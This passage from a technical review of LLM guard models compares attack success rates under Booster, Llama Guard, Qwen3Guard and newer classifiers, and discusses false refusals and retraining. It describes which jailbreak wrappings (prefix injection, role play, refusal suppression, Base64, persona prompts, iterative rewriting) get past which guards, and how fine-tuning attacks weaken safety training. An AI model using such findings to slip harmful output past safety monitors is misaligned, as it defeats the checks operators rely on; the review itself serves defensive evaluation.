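The team, from NVIDIA and the security company Lakera, first measured which attacks survived from stage to stage by scoring the output at three stages from 0 to 1, where 1 is a fully successful attack. For attacks hidden in retrieved documents, the mean score fell from 0.38 to 0.17 by the final report. For harmful requests directly from the user, it rose from 0.42 to 0.44, so the extra processing gave no protection. The team therefore put its guard, the smallest Qwen3Guard, at the final stage. At the two earlier stages, where the assistant summarises sources and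 revises the summary, it added safety rules to the model's prompt.

For the main test, a DeepSeek model wrote 2,200 harmful research topics, 200 in each of 11 categories, and embedded them in real scientific subjects such as neuroscience. Adding the guard and the prompt rules cut the attack success rate from 24.0% to 3.7%, or from about 528 harmful reports to about 81. Requests for personal information and for unauthorised advice were among those that still got through. Judging these requests depends on facts outside the text, such as whether this service may give medical advice, which could explain why a general-purpose guard misses some of them.

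This is useful evidence that a set of defences that needs few resources can help a lot, but it doesn't show how much the guard adds, because the guard and the prompt rules were introduced together and the paper gives no figure for the guard alone. In a separate test, prompt rules at the final stage roughly halved the risk from a few attacks hidden in documents, but each attack still worked at least once.

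The residual rate of 3.7% is also uncertain. The three language models that the team considered as judges agreed on only 66% of cases, so judging errors could easily be larger than the rate itself. Such errors are less likely to explain the fall of 20 percentage points, especially since the team deliberately avoided using a guard model as the judge. Ghosh and colleagues call the effect on task completion "minimal" and the added delay "acceptable" but give no numbers for either, and they don't report a false refusal rate.

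A guard at the last stage, however, blocks a harmful request only after the assistant has done all the searching and drafting. That is tolerable here because the tools can only search, but it would not be for an agent that could send or delete things before the guard checked the request.

### The engineering work

A single model needs hosting, tests and logs. Adding a guard requires a second set of most of these, plus code to keep the two sets consistent. The accounts cited here are good evidence that these tasks exist, but weak evidence of how much work they take. Neither Uber nor NVIDIA reports staff hours. Pal and colleagues rate the "operational complexity" of four guard designs as low, medium or high, based on their own judgement rather than measurements.

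The guard needs its own serving process. Uber runs it on a separate pool of accelerators, and a router sends each call to a healthy machine in the same region, because a failed guard would hold up every conversation. Uber measured guard calls as about 30% faster on this specialised system than on its earlier general-purpose one. The instructions and policy make up about 93% of the guard's input and are the same every time, so much of the design is built around processing them once and reusing the result.

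The application also has to maintain two prompt formats, one for each model. Guards use different templates, so replacing one means rewriting and retesting the code that fills in its template. Mistakes in this code are easy to miss because the guard still outputs a label. *Protect* measured the delay of several open guards and attributed much of the variation to their templates, which turn the same user message into inputs of very different lengths.

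Someone has to translate the guard's categories into the product's own policy, and this is the task with the best measurements. Pal and colleagues began with a guard that had only a general description of each agent. They then gave the guard a list of allowed kinds of requests and answers, and revised the list once after studying the errors. Detection rose from 92.6% to 97.0% for attacks and from 57.3% to 93.5% for out-of-scope messages, while wrongful blocks stayed below 4%. A list of forbidden behaviour on its own caught only 14.5% of out-of-scope messages, and adding it to the allowed list raised wrongful blocks from 3.6% to 8.2%.

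For a narrow product, then, it seems better to describe what the service is for than to list everything it must not do. This advice is less helpful for a general chatbot, whose allowed list would have no obvious end. The results probably also look somewhat better than they should, because the team labelled its test messages using the same allowed lists that it gave the guard, although the improvement also appeared on messages not used in the revision. The policy text also needs protecting, because automated attackers did best when they had the exact list, though the guard still blocked over 85% of their attacks.

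Changing either model calls for retesting the whole stack. A new answering model may phrase its answers differently, and the old answer threshold may no longer suit them. Uber tests each new policy on three sets of examples: one of clear-cut cases, one of attacks and difficult boundary cases, and one of samples from real traffic. A policy that passes all three goes into *shadow mode*, where the guard labels live traffic without blocking anything, and then into a limited rollout. A person approves every activation, and the old policy stays available in case the new one must be withdrawn. Uber designed this process mainly for policy updates, but the same sets would also work for testing a new answering model if the builder runs them through both layers.

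Logs have to link each block to the policy version that caused it, so that engineers can work out why the same request passed one day and was blocked the next. Uber records the decision, policy version, delay and outcome for every call, and keeps message text only in limited samples that it minimises or redacts. Engineers can calculate the block rate from these logs, but they need labelled examples to measure the error rate. A stronger model labels production messages without access to the guard's decisions, and reviewers settle the disagreements and check some of the agreements. Uber reports that its guard wrongly blocks under 1% and wrongly allows under 2% in production, but gives no sample sizes.

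Finally, people whose harmless requests get blocked need a way to appeal. Uber's developers and security analysts review errors that monitoring turns up, and may widen the allowed list in response. This internal review will miss any mistake that monitoring misses. A company that rents its guard may itself have to appeal to the provider. Microsoft, for example, lets customers change the severity levels, but they need its approval to turn the filter off.

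### Tuning the settings automatically

Part of this work is choosing settings, which software can partly automate. *Auto-Tuning Safety Guardrails for Black-Box Large Language Models* (Abdulkadir, 2025) added a small harmfulness classifier and four optional safety instructions to Mistral-7B-Instruct. Each instruction could be on or off, and the classifier had three modes, which makes $2^4 \times 3 = 48$ combinations. A grid search tested each combination on 50 malware requests, 50 jailbreak prompts and 50 harmless requests.

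Abdulkadir then used Optuna, a program that tries some settings, looks at the scores and picks the next ones to try. The score to minimise was

$$0.4 \, ASR_{\text{malware}} + 0.4 \, ASR_{\text{jailbreak}} + 0.1 \, H_{\text{harmless}} + 0.1 \, L$$

where $H_{\text{harmless}}$ is the share of harmless requests whose answers the classifier flagged and $L$ is the delay, with all terms normalised. After 24 trials, the search found settings about as good as the best in the grid, in roughly an eighth of the time.

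The saving is weak evidence for the search method because each trial used only 10 prompts per dataset. The search needed 720 prompts, compared with 7,200 for the grid, but retesting the best five settings on the full datasets brings the total to 1,470. A plain grid search with 10 prompts per dataset would have needed 1,440.

The safety scores have a bigger problem, because the same classifier both filtered the answers and scored the results. In "mild" mode, the application replaced every answer that scored 0.5 or more with a stock refusal, yet the classifier still counted 90% of jailbreak attempts as successes when no safety instructions were on. If the cut-off for counting a success was also 0.5, all of those "successes" must have been stock refusals that the classifier labelled harmful, perhaps because of the request next to them. This may explain why the published jailbreak rate never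 fell below 88% under any setting. The mode names are also misleading, because "strict" replaced only answers that scored 0.8 or more and so blocked less than "mild".

Automated tuning is still worth trying, since it needs no access to the answering model's weights. But the program will optimise for whatever the judge measures, so a builder should use a separate judge and count false refusals directly.

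## Measuring what the guard adds to safety training

The simplest way to measure what a guard adds is to send the same harmful requests to the same safety-tuned model with the guard off and then on. Jiang and Pan made this comparison for Booster and Llama Guard in work presented at the NeurIPS conference. Their main aim was to test their own defence, MetaDefense, and Booster with Llama Guard was one of nine systems they compared it with. Their results are good evidence that the guard helps, but they leave out some of the comparisons a builder would most want.

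### The set-up

The experiment uses the fine-tuning attack described earlier, with 100 harmful examples among the customer's 1,000. The alignment data contains 2,500 direct harmful requests with refusals, 2,500 with harmful answers, and 5,000 harmless requests from Alpaca, a public collection of instructions. After 20 passes over the customer's file, the attacker sends new harmful requests in the same template as the harmful examples.

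The ordinary task is labelling sentences as positive or negative (SST2), sorting news stories by topic (AGNews) or solving school maths problems (GSM8K). Jiang and Pan repeated the procedure for each task with each of the four templates, producing twelve fine-tuned versions of each model for every safety-training method. They used LLaMA-2-7B, which has no chat training, and two chat models that already had their makers' safety training, Qwen-2.5-3B-Instruct and LLaMA-3.2-3B-Instruct.

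The judge is a moderation model from the makers of BeaverTails, a dataset of harmful questions and answers. *ExpGuard* describes it as a classifier that checks a request and its answer together for 14 categories of harm. Its threshold for harm seems low. In an example from *Booster*, a user asks how deep to bury a body so that a search dog won't find it. One model's answer gives a rough depth after a disclaimer that it can't give a precise figure, and the judge labels this violence, aiding and abetting, and incitement. A successful attack here means that the model complied with a harmful request, though its answer may not have been very useful.

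### Scores with and without the guard

The table gives attack success rates (ASRs) in percent, averaged over the three tasks. The share stopped is the percentage of Booster's failures that disappeared when the guard was on:

$$\text{share stopped} = \frac{ASR_{\text{Booster}} - ASR_{\text{stack}}}{ASR_{\text{Booster}}}$$

The last column shows MetaDefense, which trains the answering model to label requests and partial answers itself.

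| Model | Template | Booster alone | Booster + Llama Guard | Share stopped | MetaDefense |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | Direct (seen) | 3.5 | 2.6 | 26 | 1.0 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | Prefix injection | 63.6 | 22.2 | 65 | 1.7 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | Role play | 50.1 | 27.3 | 46 | 7.2 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | Refusal suppression | 54.5 | 29.5 | 46 | 4.1 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | Direct (seen) | 42.2 | 21.4 | 49 | 0.1 |
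| Qwen-2.5-3B | Prefix injection | 60.2 | 28.8 | 52 | 2.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | Role play | 55.6 | 32.4 | 42 | 0.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | Refusal suppression | 68.9 | 37.0 | 46 | 11.1 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | Direct (seen) | 31.3 | 16.8 | 46 | 0.1 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | Prefix injection | 56.5 | 26.2 | 54 | 9.1 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | Role play | 49.2 | 27.8 | 43 | 1.5 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | Refusal suppression | 51.8 | 30.7 | 41 | 4.3 |

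On the unseen templates, the guard stopped between 41% and 65% of the harmful answers that Booster let through. The largest gain was on prefix injection with LLaMA-2-7B, where harmful answers fell from 636 to 222 per thousand requests. With refusal suppression on Qwen, more than one request in three still succeeded even with the guard. MetaDefense did better than the stack in every row, usually by a wide margin.

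The guard also narrowed the differences between models and tasks. Across individual tasks, Booster's ASR on unseen templates ranged from 32.8% to 71.2%, while the stack's ranged from 20.5% to 37.6%. This may be because the guard accepts roughly the same harmful exchanges whichever model is answering, and these make up most of the remaining ASR. If so, better safety training would lower the remaining ASR only to the extent that it taught the model to refuse those requests.

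Jiang and Pan did not repeat their experiments and report no error bars, because the runs take a lot of compute and their method's improvements are large. This is less of a problem for measuring the guard's effect than for the other comparisons. Both Booster columns appear to come from the same fine-tuned models, since their task accuracies match to within 0.1 points, so luck in training should affect both. But different safety-training methods involve separate training runs, so a gap of a couple of points between them could easily be noise.

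### Why the guard added so little on direct requests

With direct requests on LLaMA-2-7B, the guard lowered the ASR by only 0.9 points. Booster had left few harmful answers to stop, but the guard also stopped a smaller share of them, 26% compared with almost half on the other two models. That share is uncertain because the number of answers is small. If each test used 1,000 requests, as in *Booster*, the guard stopped 27 of about 106 harmful answers over the three tasks.

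A likely reason is that the same requests are difficult for both the guard and the model. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) wrote indirect, direct and blunt versions of 647 harmful requests, keeping the intent of each request the same. He sent each version eight times to Gemma-4-31B-IT, a safety-tuned model from Google, and counted a version as answered if the model complied at least once. The model answered 340 of the indirect versions, 71 of the direct ones and 12 of the blunt ones.

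Karne then set several guards so that each flagged 1% of 10,000 harmless chat messages. Llama Guard 3 flagged 83% of the direct requests that the model refused, but only 35% of those the model answered. With indirect wording, it flagged 26% of the refused requests and 4% of the answered ones. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard did much better than Llama Guard 3 on indirect requests, flagging 63% of the refused ones and 55% of the answered ones. With direct wording, it flagged 78% of the refused requests and 39% of the answered ones. The model and the guards both seem to treat blunt wording as a sign of harm, so softer wording gets past both.

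The "share stopped" column likewise covers only the requests that got past the model. Booster had already dealt with 96.5% of direct requests on LLaMA-2-7B, and the remaining 3.5% were probably harder than average for the guard too.

Karne's figures may not apply directly to this stack. His guards read only the request, and a check on the answer might catch more. He also used a model that had not been fine-tuned on harmful examples. After a fine-tuning attack, a model answers many blunt requests that it used to refuse, and a guard can easily recognise these. A guard should therefore add more to an attacked model than to an intact one, and the fairly high shares in the table are consistent with this.

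### Does the stack beat a single defence?

Jiang and Pan write that hybrid defences such as this one lower the ASR more than defences that work at a single stage. Their own separately trained classifier is one exception, as it had a far lower ASR than the stack in every row. Without it, the claim holds for ten of the twelve combinations of model and template. It fails on Qwen, for direct requests and role play:

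| Defence on Qwen-2.5-3B | Direct ASR | Role-play ASR | Task accuracy, direct runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added safety training | 52.0 | 66.0 | 79.5 |
| Plain safety training | 19.5 | 28.3 | 73.6 |
| Vaccine | 14.1 | 21.4 | 70.4 |
| Booster | 42.2 | 55.6 | 79.7 |
| Booster + Llama Guard | 21.4 | 32.4 | 79.7 |

The gap on direct requests between the stack and plain training is small enough to be noise, but the gaps between the stack and Vaccine are less likely to be. BackdoorAlign and PTST also beat the stack in both columns. BackdoorAlign adds safety examples with a secret trigger to the customer's file, and PTST uses one system prompt during fine-tuning and a different one afterwards.

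The problem is Booster rather than the guard, which stopped 49% and 42% of the failures here. Booster's ASRs on Qwen were much closer to those of the model with no added safety training than to those of the plainly trained model. With refusal suppression, Booster's ASR was 68.9%, higher than the 65.3% with no added training.

Booster kept the customer's task accuracy about 6 points higher than plain training and 9 points higher than Vaccine. On the maths problems, it scored 59.7%, compared with 52.0% for plain training and 46.9% for Vaccine. A provider might accept some extra risk for the higher accuracy, but the accuracy may be high partly because the safety training changed the model so little.

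Booster's failure on the smaller Qwen could come from poor settings. The method can work on a related model, Qwen2-7B, where *Booster* reports an ASR of 1.6%, compared with 25.5% for plain training. Jiang and Pan made only 5 passes over the alignment data with Qwen, compared with 20 for LLaMA-2-7B, and they don't give the values of $\lambda$ and $\alpha$ they used. In *Booster*, raising $\lambda$ from 20 to 100 increased the ASR from 5.2% to 77.2%.

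A poor choice of safety training also makes the stack less safe. If Llama Guard had stopped the same 49% of plain training's failures on direct requests, the residual ASR would have been about 10%, less than half that of Booster's stack. This is only a guess, because the experiment didn't test plain training with Llama Guard, and the share of failures the guard stops depends on which ones remain after training.

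When the customer's task was maths, Vaccine alone had a lower ASR than the stack in seven of the twelve combinations of model and template, which the averages over the three tasks don't show. But its accuracy was usually lower, for example about 49% on LLaMA-3.2-3B, compared with about 60% for the stack.

### The missing arms

To separate the contributions of safety training and the guard, an experiment needs four arms on the same model: neither, training only, guard only, and both. The main results have no guard-only arm. An appendix has one for LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, the chat version of the first model, with news sorting as the only task. But that model has no arm with both, so none of the models has all four. These are the ASRs for the news task:

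| Model and defence | Direct | Prefix injection | Role play | Refusal suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B, neither | 78.1 | 84.0 | 78.5 | 76.5 |
| LLaMA-2-7B, Booster only | 3.0 | 66.2 | 54.5 | 63.4 |
| LLaMA-2-7B, guard only | not tested | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| LLaMA-2-7B, both | 2.1 | 20.5 | 28.6 | 32.8 |
| LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, neither | 67.0 | 73.0 | 72.9 | 66.9 |
| LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, Booster only | 14.3 | 48.7 | 23.3 | 58.4 |
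| LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, guard only | 27.2 | 29.1 | 37.9 | 36.8 |
| LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, both | not tested | not tested | not tested | not tested |

On the chat model, the guard alone stopped between 45% and 60% of harmful answers. Booster did better than the guard on direct requests and role play, but worse on the other two templates. The two seem to have different strengths, which is encouraging for combining them.

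On unseen templates, the chat model with only the guard came within 4 to 9 points of the full stack on LLaMA-2-7B. On direct requests, the gap was 25 points. These results suggest that most of the full stack's protection comes from the guard on unseen templates and from Booster on direct requests, but they don't establish it, because the comparison is between two different models.

The guard-only row is probably the most useful for a company that puts a guard around a finished model. "Neither" means that Jiang and Pan added no safety training of their own, but LLaMA-2-7B-Chat already had Meta's. In the guard-only arm, they therefore tested a hybrid stack of safety training and a guard, after a fine-tuning attack.

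The missing arms would have taken little compute to run. A guard doesn't change the answering model, so a researcher can save every request and answer from the unguarded models and run the guard over them afterwards. That would fill in both empty rows without more training and show how often the request check and the answer check each caught something. The paper's main text describes Llama Guard as checking requests and responses, but an appendix describes it as judging only complete responses. The stack took less time on harmful requests than Booster alone, which suggests that it blocked at least some of them before the model answered.

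The appendices also vary the attack, but they don't test the stack. One experiment changes the share of harmful examples in the customer's file, using prefix injection and news sorting on LLaMA-2-7B. Booster's ASR was 66.2% with the usual 10% of harmful examples, 65.2% with 30%, and 76.4% with none. Prefix injection therefore gets past Booster on this model without any harmful fine-tuning. On a model without chat training, this template supplies the first words of the answer, whereas on a chat model it is only a request to start with those words. The guard's best result, the 65% in the first table, may therefore reflect its value against a prompt attack more than against a fine-tuning attack.

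Longer fine-tuning also weakened Booster. On Qwen, with the same task and template, the ASR rose from 59.4% after 20 passes to 71.2% after 100. We don't know whether the guard would catch the additional harmful answers.

### An early guard and small models

Jiang and Pan don't state which version of Llama Guard they used, but their memory figures and their citation of the 2023 paper suggest it was the first. The stack needed exactly twice as much memory as LLaMA-2-7B alone, which is consistent with a guard built on the same model.

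This guard missed about half of the failures, which is unsurprising given its earlier scores. On a scale where 1 is perfect, Inan and colleagues measured 0.945 for requests and 0.953 for answers on their own test set, but only 0.626 on ToxicChat, a set of real user messages. The judge also checks for 14 categories of harm while the 2023 guard's policy has six, so some of the misses may be answers that the guard correctly accepted under its own policy. The results aren't broken down by category, so we can't tell how many.

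A current guard would probably do better. *RealGuard* (2026) ranks the candidates in the same order as Wu and colleagues did, with F1 scores on answers of 65.1 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3, 64.4 for Llama Guard 4 and about 80 for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard. These scores don't translate directly into the share of failures a guard would stop.

The answering models have only 3 to 7 billion parameters, so it is unclear how the results would change with a much larger model. A better safety-tuned model should leave fewer failures for the guard to catch, but if Karne's explanation is right, those failures will be harder to catch. Jiang and Pan also attacked one commercial model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, and harmful fine-tuning raised its ASR from 15.0% to 54.0%. They then tested MetaDefense on it, but not Llama Guard or the stack.

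### Task accuracy and false refusals

Adding the guard never changed accuracy on any ordinary task, such as sorting news or solving maths problems, by more than 0.1 points. This is weak evidence about false refusals in general, because few of these inputs resemble harmful requests. A service that answers questions about medicines or computer security would give the guard many more chances to make a mistake.

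Accuracy is also a poor measure of false refusals, because it falls only when the guard blocks a request that the model would have answered correctly. LLaMA-2-7B with Booster solved only about 16% of the maths problems, so the guard could have wrongly blocked several of them without changing the score. Jiang and Pan report false positives on the same three tasks for the request check in their own method, but not for Llama Guard.

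The narrow tasks may also make Booster look better than it would in a general assistant. *Booster* includes a fourth task, AlpacaEval, made up of general instructions. Booster's ASR on that task was 36.7%, compared with 6.4% to 8.3% on the other three. This was hardly better than the 40.7% for plain training, even though the harmful requests were direct. The AlpacaEval run made 100 passes over the customer's data instead of 20, which may explain part of the difference between tasks. Jiang and Pan's experiment leaves AlpacaEval out. If a customer fine-tunes a general assistant, the guard could therefore have many more harmful answers to catch than Jiang and Pan's direct-request results on LLaMA-2-7B suggest.

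## Testing the guard on unseen templates and repairing its gaps

On LLaMA-2-7B, Booster with Llama Guard let through between 22% and 30% of harmful requests in unseen templates. A classifier that Jiang and Pan trained themselves let through less than 1% of the same attacks in every template. Both systems pair the answering model with a separate guard, so that design doesn't explain why Booster with Llama Guard let so many requests through.

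### A classifier trained on the provider's own data

The classifier is a language model that turns a request into a list of numbers, plus a layer that turns the list into a probability of harm. Jiang and Pan trained it on the harmful requests in the provider's alignment data and on harmless ones from Alpaca. The harmful requests were all direct, so the classifier had not seen the other three templates either. It reads the requests but not the model's answers. The model it guards seems to have had no added safety training, since its task accuracies exactly match those of the untreated model. The untreated model gave harmful answers to about 80% of the attack requests.

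The result held for a classifier built on Qwen, which let through at most 1.1% of requests. A classifier built on LLaMA-3.2-3B with the same training data and method let through 8.1% of requests in one unseen template, but 0.2% or less in the other two. A classifier can therefore block nearly all requests in two new templates and still let through many more in a third.

The most obvious reason for the classifier's success is its training data. The attack requests were not in the alignment data but probably came from the same collection, so the classifier had been trained on the same topics in similar wording. Llama Guard's training data came from elsewhere. The harmless inputs, from the three narrow tasks, were also easy to tell apart from attacks.

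Policy mismatch probably matters too, since the judge covers more categories of harm than the guard's policy. In the guard-only test on the chat model, the attack success rate was 27% for direct requests and 29% to 38% for unseen templates, so most of the requests that got past the guard in a template would probably have got past it without one. The rates may be close partly because the guard also read the answers, which can look similar whichever template produced them.

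A threshold set too high would produce similar misses, and lowering it would catch them without any retraining.

A builder can test these explanations on saved exchanges that the guard missed. Someone first labels them by hand under the guard's own policy, and any that don't violate it are policy mismatches. The builder then lowers the threshold and counts how many of the remaining exchanges the guard catches and how many harmless requests it starts to flag. Catching the exchanges it still misses probably requires new training data. In Jiang and Pan's experiment, training data and policy are hard to separate because the provider's harmful examples also define what the provider counts as harmful. Training on them fixes both problems, so a provider with a few thousand such examples has good reason to try its own classifier.

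### The same requests in new wrapping

A guard learns from labelled examples which features of a text are associated with harm, and most of those examples are plainly worded. A template can hide these features by encoding the words, or surround them with a page of innocent-looking instructions. The guard then has to classify text unlike its training examples.

Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptiveGuard*, tested a Llama Guard model with 8 billion parameters on 100 unsafe prompts from a public safety dataset, both plain and disguised in three ways. The guard caught 72 of the plain prompts. It caught 50 when a role-play frame split the request into pieces, 20 when the request was inside program code, and 12 when it was in Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits.

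Because the harmful content stayed the same, policy mismatch can explain at most the 28 prompts that the guard missed in plain form. The guard caught the other 72 in plain form but missed at least 60 of them in Base64. However, the test did not include an answering model. A missed prompt does harm only if the model behind the guard decodes it and complies, and a check on the answer may still catch the result.

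Newer guards have different weak spots. In *GuardrailAgent*, Chang, Chu and colleagues (2026) ran Llama Guard 4 on both requests and answers. It caught every Base64 attack but only 49% of attacks that used AIM, a well-known persona prompt. PromptGuard, a small Meta model for checking requests, caught all of the AIM attacks but none of the Base64 ones. An average over attacks would hide these differences. Llama Guard 4 may also flag encoded text regardless of its content, which only a test with harmless encoded requests would reveal.

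### Public prompts and newly written ones

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) reports the largest of these guard-only tests, with ten guards and 1,445 prompts. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard was the most accurate, classifying 85.3% of the prompts correctly. It caught 82.0% of the harmful prompts and passed 91.2% of the harmless ones. The 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 caught 21.8% of the harmful prompts, and a community release of the 7-billion-parameter Llama Guard caught 4.5%. These two passed 97% to 99% of the harmless prompts.

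The smallest Llama Guard 3 behaved differently, catching 57.6% of harmful prompts and passing only 64.1% of harmless ones. Its overall accuracy was still higher than the 8-billion-parameter version's (59.9% compared with 48.4%), because nearly two-thirds of the prompts were harmful, so flagging more text raised the score. Overall accuracy on such a mix is a poor basis for choosing which guard to deploy.

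Young also compared guards' accuracy on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 newly written ones. Qwen3Guard's accuracy fell from 91.0% on the public prompts to 33.8% on the new ones, and every other guard he tested on both sets also did worse on the new prompts. But the public set has 800 harmful prompts and 500 harmless ones, while the new set has 135 and 10, so a guard that passes nearly everything would have higher accuracy on the public set.

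Young's published totals are enough to estimate how many harmful prompts each guard caught in each set, if we assume that it passed the ten new harmless prompts at its usual rate:

| Guard | Harmless passed (%) | Reported accuracy, public → new (%) | Estimated harmful caught, public → new (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 91 | 91 → 34 | 91 → 30 |
| WildGuard 7B | 92 | 87 → 42 | 85 → 38 |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 88 | 85 → 47 | 83 → 44 |
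| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 66 | 56 → 50 | 50 → 49 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 97 | 51 → 25 | 22 → 20 |

The estimates for the new set could be off by several points. Even so, Llama Guard 3's 26-point drop seems to come almost entirely from the mix, since it caught about a fifth of the harmful prompts in both sets. The drops for Qwen3Guard, WildGuard and the newer Granite Guardian are real and very large.

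Young suggests that the best guards may have overfitted to public prompts or had them in their training data, though he says he can't prove it. Another explanation is that the new prompts are labelled more strictly. The printed examples include a customer who asks for a late refund because her grandmother has died and a student who wants to know how ransomware works for a thesis. A typical guard's policy doesn't forbid a refund request, so "safe" would be the right label. No guard caught more than a quarter of the requests framed as corporate work, but some of those are questions a security consultant might reasonably ask. The content, the wrapping and the labelling standard all changed between the two sets, so the comparison can't show how much of the drop is due to wrapping.

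The smallest Llama Guard 3 and the older Granite Guardian lost the least accuracy, so Young suggests they may be better choices against new attacks. This seems like poor advice for most services, since both blocked more than a third of the harmless prompts.

### A test with held-out families

A builder can get a more informative result by changing one thing at a time:

1. Write harmful requests that clearly violate the guard's own policy, and a harmless counterpart on the same topic for each.
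2. Put every request, harmful or harmless, into every template, and keep the plain versions for comparison.
3. Sort the templates into families by how they work.
4. Leave one whole family out of everything that shapes the guard, including its training data, the examples in its prompt and the choice of threshold. Test on that family, then repeat with the next one.
5. For each family, report the share of harmful requests caught and the share of harmless requests flagged.

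Holding out random prompts doesn't test the guard on unseen templates. If 50 role-play prompts go into training and another 50 into the test, both sets contain the same template with different requests inside. The guard can score perfectly by memorising that template, so the score doesn't measure how well it handles new ones.

Sorting by mechanism matters because attacks with different names can work in much the same way. *MEMBRANE* (Choi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) defines eight mechanisms, including persuasion, assumed personas, encodings and requests split into fragments, which make a reasonable starting list. Its own held-out test, however, left out one named attack at a time. When it left out PAIR, in which an attacking model keeps rewriting a request until it works, the guard could still learn from TAP, which does much the same with a branching search. This may partly explain the guard's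 fairly good result on PAIR.

Most tests omit harmless requests written in the same templates as the harmful ones. Suppose a guard catches 95% of harmful requests in a role-play frame. If it also flags 90% of harmless requests in that frame, it has learned to detect role play and will be useless to a service whose customers write fiction. Choi and colleagues pair each harmful request with a harmless one, but they don't put the harmless ones in templates. People rated how harmful these harmless requests looked at an average of 1.23 on a scale from 1 to 5, and Llama Guard 3 refused the same 3.4% of them in all six attack settings.

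A hundred requests per family are enough to find large gaps. At a catch rate near 50%, chance alone can move the result by about 10 percentage points either way. High scores need more caution, because a guard that catches 50 out of 50 requests could still be missing around 6% of such requests.

A builder who uses an already trained guard usually doesn't know which templates were in its training data and can't hold any out. The guard may have seen every public template, so the builder should also test it on templates written in-house and report those results separately. Labelling the in-house set under the guard's own policy would avoid the ambiguity in Young's new set.

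The test should also use the same prompt format as the application. In Young's comparison, the accuracy of one small guard, ShieldGemma 2B, ranged from 48.6% to 69.3% across seven formats, while Qwen3Guard's varied by one point. The builder should count outputs that aren't labels, because two guards answered the prompt instead of classifying it in 13.6% and 11.1% of cases. Young calls this a way to turn the guard into a source of harm, but that could only happen if the application showed the guard's output to the user. Otherwise, the application can treat the output as a missing label and withhold the exchange, as it would after a timeout.

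### Retraining the guard

Once a test has found a gap, developers can repair it directly by training the guard on examples of the attack. In *Rapid Response* (2024), an early version of this idea, Peng and colleagues generate many variants of a few observed attacks and train on those. Yang and colleagues try to automate the earlier step of recognizing that an attack is new.

Their guard, AdaptiveGuard, is a small classifier built on GPT-2, an old language model with 137 million parameters. For each request $x$, it takes the list of numbers $f(x)$ from the model's second-to-last layer and measures how far it lies from the average of the safe training prompts and from the average of the unsafe ones:

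$$d_c(x) = \sqrt{(f(x)-\mu_c)^{T}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(f(x)-\mu_c)}$$

Here $\mu_c$ is the average for class $c$, and $\Sigma$ describes how much the training prompts normally vary in each direction. If each prompt were a single number, $d_c$ would be how many standard deviations it lies from the average. If the smaller of the two distances exceeds a threshold, the guard treats the prompt as unfamiliar. In the best setting, 99% of the training prompts fell below the threshold. An unfamiliar prompt triggers a small training update that leaves the original weights fixed and adjusts a few added ones.

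Yang and colleagues applied ten attacks to 1,050 unsafe prompts. The detector flagged 95.5% of the resulting prompts as unfamiliar, and 96.8% of all the prompts it flagged were attacks. The second figure depends on the share of attacks in the test set, which was over half, and implies that the detector also flagged about 3.5% of ordinary prompts. If one request in a thousand were an attack, about 97% of the flagged prompts would be ordinary, and someone would have to label the flagged prompts before the guard trained on them. The detector had also trained on 17,176 prompts from a public jailbreak collection, so it may already have seen some of the ten attacks.

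AdaptiveGuard needed a median of two training examples to reach its best catch rate on an attack, and Llama Guard, retrained in the same way, needed a median of four. Attacks that used Base64 or translation into Zulu took longer. When one copy of AdaptiveGuard was trained on the ten attacks in sequence, it caught 100% of each attack's prompts by the end of that attack's stage.

These rates come from 50 held-out prompts per attack, in the same template as the training examples. They show that the guard can learn a template it has just seen, which is useful because attackers reuse templates. They don't measure whether learning nine attacks helps the guard catch the tenth, or whether it still catches the first attack after learning the last. Yang and colleagues already had the data to test both.

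The updates' effect on false refusals is unclear. After the updates, AdaptiveGuard had an F1 score of about 85% on 954 plainly worded prompts, almost the same as before, while the retrained 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard had about 80%. Updating all of AdaptiveGuard's weights would have lowered its score by about 5 points, so the smaller updates are the better choice. But F1 doesn't separate false refusals from misses, and none of the harmless prompts was in an attack template. Every update used a harmful example, and the easiest thing for a guard to learn from two harmful prompts in the same template is that the template itself means harm. Because this test couldn't have detected that, builders who retrain a guard should add harmless requests in the new template to each update.

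### Updating a memory instead of the weights

Another way to repair a guard is to give it stored notes about attacks, without changing its weights. In the system built by Choi and colleagues, each note describes one attack mechanism, when to block a request that uses it, and when to allow a similar but harmless request. The system retrieves the notes most similar to an incoming request, uses a language model to discard the irrelevant ones, and adds the rest to the guard's prompt before the guard judges the request. The guard is a general-purpose Qwen model with 8 billion parameters.

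The system builds the memory from pairs of requests, one harmful and one harmless. If the guard misclassifies either one, a language model adds a new entry, revises an old one or deletes one that caused the error. Without the paired updates, the false refusal rate rose from 3.5% to 15.3% on chat requests and from 6.3% to 26.2% on tasks for an agent with tools.

For their held-out test, Choi and colleagues built the memory from five attacks and then sent a stream of the sixth, mixed with harmless requests. The guard judged each request before the system could learn from it. The table gives the share of harmful requests that got past the guard and the false refusal rate, both in percent, first with the memory frozen and then near the end of the stream:

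| Withheld attack | Chat, harmful passed | Chat, false refusals | Agent, harmful passed | Agent, false refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated rewriting (PAIR) | 17.2 → 16.4 | 5.0 → 5.1 | 42.0 → 23.2 | 4.0 → 10.7 |
| Persuasion (PAP) | 46.6 → 27.0 | 2.5 → 5.4 | 73.9 → 34.5 | 5.1 → 17.0 |
| Branching search (TAP) | 15.9 → 8.0 | 2.8 → 4.5 | 27.8 → 14.3 | 9.1 → 15.1 |
| Nested instructions (ReNeLLM) | 13.4 → 3.2 | 2.8 → 3.6 | 31.2 → 1.8 | 7.4 → 13.0 |
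| Altered characters (FlipAttack) | 15.0 → 0.7 | 5.0 → 4.8 | 33.0 → 6.5 | 8.0 → 17.6 |
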